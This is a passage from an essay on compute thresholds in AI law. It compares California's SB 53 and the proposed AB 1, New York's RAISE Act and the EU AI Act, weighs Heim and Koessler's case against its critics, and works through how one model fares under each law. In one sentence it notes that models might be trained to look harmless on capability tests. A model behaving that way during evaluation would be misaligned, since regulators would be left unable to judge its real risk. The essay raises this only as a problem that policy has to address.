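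*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind this. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws by making companies disclose what they do and letting the state check it. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that the threshold might miss some risks, since models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025, in ETO AGORA's database of AI legislation).

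New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was first drafted with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. The governor and legislature then agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than SB 53's, but CSIS notes that it lacks the whistleblower protections found in most such laws. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Illinois also used SB 53 as its model.

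### The argument for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds comes down to these premises:

1. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, whether through misuse or because more people depend on them.
2. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins.
3. A developer using given methods cannot cut compute much without getting a weaker model.
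4. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.
5. Large training runs are expensive, so the companies above a high threshold can afford to comply.
6. No other available measure has all of these advantages.

They conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

Premise 2 is the most solid. Before training Llama 3 405B, for example, Meta could have multiplied 6 by 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens to get 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within about 5 percent of the known total. That estimate would have been enough to show that the model would exceed the European threshold. A test for dangerous abilities would be more informative, but nobody can run one until the model exists, and some precautions, such as protecting the parameters from theft, have to be in place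 by then.

Premise 1 is weaker, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. For example, if each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

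For this reason they want a crude measure to trigger only duties that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. In their view, a developer that passes the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold in this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the systemic risks it poses, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

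Heim and Koessler think both laws mostly fit this pattern. The US order mainly required reporting. The EU Act goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks, but the details can depend on the test results.

Their advice on post-training has held up less well. They wanted to count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a burden. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but thought it unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Since then, developers have greatly increased the compute they spend on reasoning training. From the start, Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counted the compute used for everything done to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training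 text. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Objections and replies

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. One example is Falcon 180B, an open-weight model that Meta's much smaller Llama-3 8B easily outperforms. Falcon also took about five times as much compute to train. Gupta and colleagues list it at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Llama-3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²³.

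This is good evidence against ranking models by compute, but a filter doesn't have to rank them. Both models are well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator using that threshold would have examined neither. The filter fails only if a model below the threshold is dangerous enough to need attention. A fivefold difference in efficiency could let this happen. A developer using Llama's methods might need only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match an inefficiently trained model of 2 × 10²⁵, and so avoid the duties that apply to the other model's developer.

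Hooker also objected that the thresholds ignore harm from existing systems. Large models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak memorized private data, but these problems appear far below 10²⁵ operations. When Hooker wrote in 2024, no deployed model met the American threshold. Governments were using scarce expertise on dangers they expected in future, and Hooker wanted them to state clearly what those dangers were.

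Heim and Koessler answer that most AI rules should have no compute threshold. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems can arise with a model of any size. The AI Act covers both through other provisions. This reply is fair for the EU but less convincing for the United States, where Congress had passed no comparable rules for the thresholds to complement.

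Hooker also warns that a compute threshold invites manipulation, especially if the law is vague about what to count. Heim and Koessler agree that there is no standard method for counting compute, but consider the details unimportant because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. A developer that miscounts by 20 percent will usually be well past the threshold with its next model. This argument doesn't cover a developer that deliberately stops at 9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵.

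Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes the related argument that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. This is true, though the added incentive is probably small. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million in rented chips, so a method that halved the compute would save about $35 million even without a law.

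Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied to such critics that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This argument was good in the GPT-4 period but has been much weaker since 2025, when GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, very likely with less training compute.

Gupta and colleagues think regulators focus on entirely the wrong thing. In their view, the danger comes from combining a model with particular data for a particular purpose, not from the model itself. They point to UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters that marks out objects in images, which has military uses such as picking targets. On a standard test it scored 81.7, against 73.4 for PaliGemma, a more general Google model with 3 billion parameters.

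The example shows that a small specialized model can beat a larger general one at the task it was built for. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's position, because they defend thresholds only for general-purpose models. They doubt that compute is a useful measure for most specialized biology tools, where data quality matters more.

Another piece of Gupta and colleagues' evidence seems to concern inference compute, which a law based on training compute would not count. They report that researchers improved image recognition in less than a year while cutting the required operations by 42 percent, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Totals that small can only be for processing a single image.

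Two models trained with equal compute can have very different abilities if one was trained mostly on chemistry papers. But a regulator cannot reduce a collection of text to one number before training starts. Data therefore seems more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than for the initial filter. The AI Act already lets the Commission use data in roughly this way.

### Should the number go up or down?

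More models pass a fixed threshold each year than the year before. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Regulators might not have the staff to examine them all, and companies with unremarkable models would have to comply.

Hooker proposes setting the threshold each year at some percentile of the models released that year, and using it together with a risk index that combines several measures. A similar approach is to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The same forecast gives a median of 14 to 16 such models a year, which one office could probably handle. When Grok-3 came out, with training compute estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner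 may well keep secret.

Always raising the threshold to keep up with the largest models would also ignore progress in algorithms. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the contested estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months is right, matching GPT-4 in late 2026 would take only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold.

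Better knowledge can also justify raising the threshold. If years of use show that models like GPT-4 are not very dangerous, there is little reason to regulate every model that can match them. Cheaper chips are another reason to raise it, since they let smaller companies train models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler do not say which of these considerations will outweigh the others. They leave it to regulators to keep revising the threshold, which the US order and the AI Act both allowed.

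### California's threshold in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. At an August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that OpenAI's Hugging Face security incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵, or to zero, would not have made this incident reportable, because the law has a separate threshold for incidents. According to KQED, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, gives a similar list: death, bodily injury, or damage of more than $1 billion.

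Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, is less sure than Snow. *ASSURE Act* (2026), a page about her new bill, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the law's reporting threshold. She had also told the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

In November, California published "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report on improving its laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the report's recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to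 design its own successors.

The governor's office did not blame the compute threshold for the law's problems or recommend a new threshold. The recommended standards for every AI company would make the threshold less important. Some of the other recommendations, including shutdown protocols and independent oversight, resemble parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

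Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. In *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the text, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the bill would lower SB 53's model threshold to 10²⁵. Among other changes, developers would have 24 hours to report incidents in which they lose control of a model, and one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The definition of catastrophic risk would start at one death or serious injury instead of 50. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the largest developers.

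The bill also replaces the revenue test. Its strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This fixes a weakness in SB 53, which does not count a start-up as large if it has billions from investors but no product to sell.

Wiener supports lowering the threshold for coverage, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Anthropic has also proposed covering large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that this would burden smaller firms.

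Training costs give Sacks's objection some support. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in rented chips, which they considered optimistic. They also cited evidence that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, which would lower the cost to around $3 million by late 2026. Even if the true figure is several times higher, many companies far smaller than OpenAI could pay it.

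But a proposal limited to large developers would exempt those companies, however much compute they used. The objection is stronger against AB 1, which would place some duties on every developer above 10²⁵. Whether those duties would be a serious burden depends on details legislators have yet to settle, such as how thorough a small company's risk assessment must be.

Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, rejects the related charge that such bills protect the leading companies from competition. He argues that the bills' meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This argument is persuasive for the strictest duties, but a growing company would still face a sudden increase in obligations when it passed $100 million in research spending, and its established rivals would already have compliance staff.

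Others would rather base the rules on what a model can do, or on the size of the company. Altman preferred capabilities in principle, and Hooker's risk index takes a similar approach. A capability test would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But someone must design the test, run it on every model that might fail it, and make sure that developers don't train their models to look harmless. Without an easy way to decide which models to test, the regulator would have to test all of them.

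Company size is easy to check from accounts but is a poor guide to danger. A bank with huge revenue may train only small models to detect fraud. This is probably why SB 53 and AB 1 both use compute to identify the models and money to identify the companies that can bear the heaviest duties. Deleting the compute threshold would not necessarily remove compute from the law. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk under existing law, even where no statute sets a threshold.

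A bipartisan draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's legislators filed their bills.

### One model under each law

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate Gupta and colleagues list for Google's Gemini 1.5. The company offers the model in the EU, California and New York, has $800 million in annual revenue, and spends $300 million a year on frontier AI research.

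| Law | Compute threshold | Is the model covered? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | No | None |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶, and a cost above $100 million | No | None |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No | None |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No | None |
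| AB 1 (proposed) | 10²⁵ | Yes | Assess catastrophic risk before use, report incidents, admit state-assigned evaluators |

The Illinois law is based on SB 53 and would probably lead to the same result. If the company had trained another model above 10²⁶, it would count as a large frontier developer in California but would not have to publish SB 53's release report for this smaller model.

If the developer were instead a start-up with $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending, the AI Act's presumption would work the same way, because it doesn't depend on the company's size. AB 1 would still cover the start-up but exempt it from the strictest duties, including those involving evaluators.

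Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how compute is counted. If 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only the main training run, and the company then uses another 6 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. That puts the model above SB 53's threshold, because California counts both stages. Heim and Koessler's preferred method counts only the main run, which would put the model at half the threshold. An outside estimate would probably be too rough to show whether the model had crossed the threshold.
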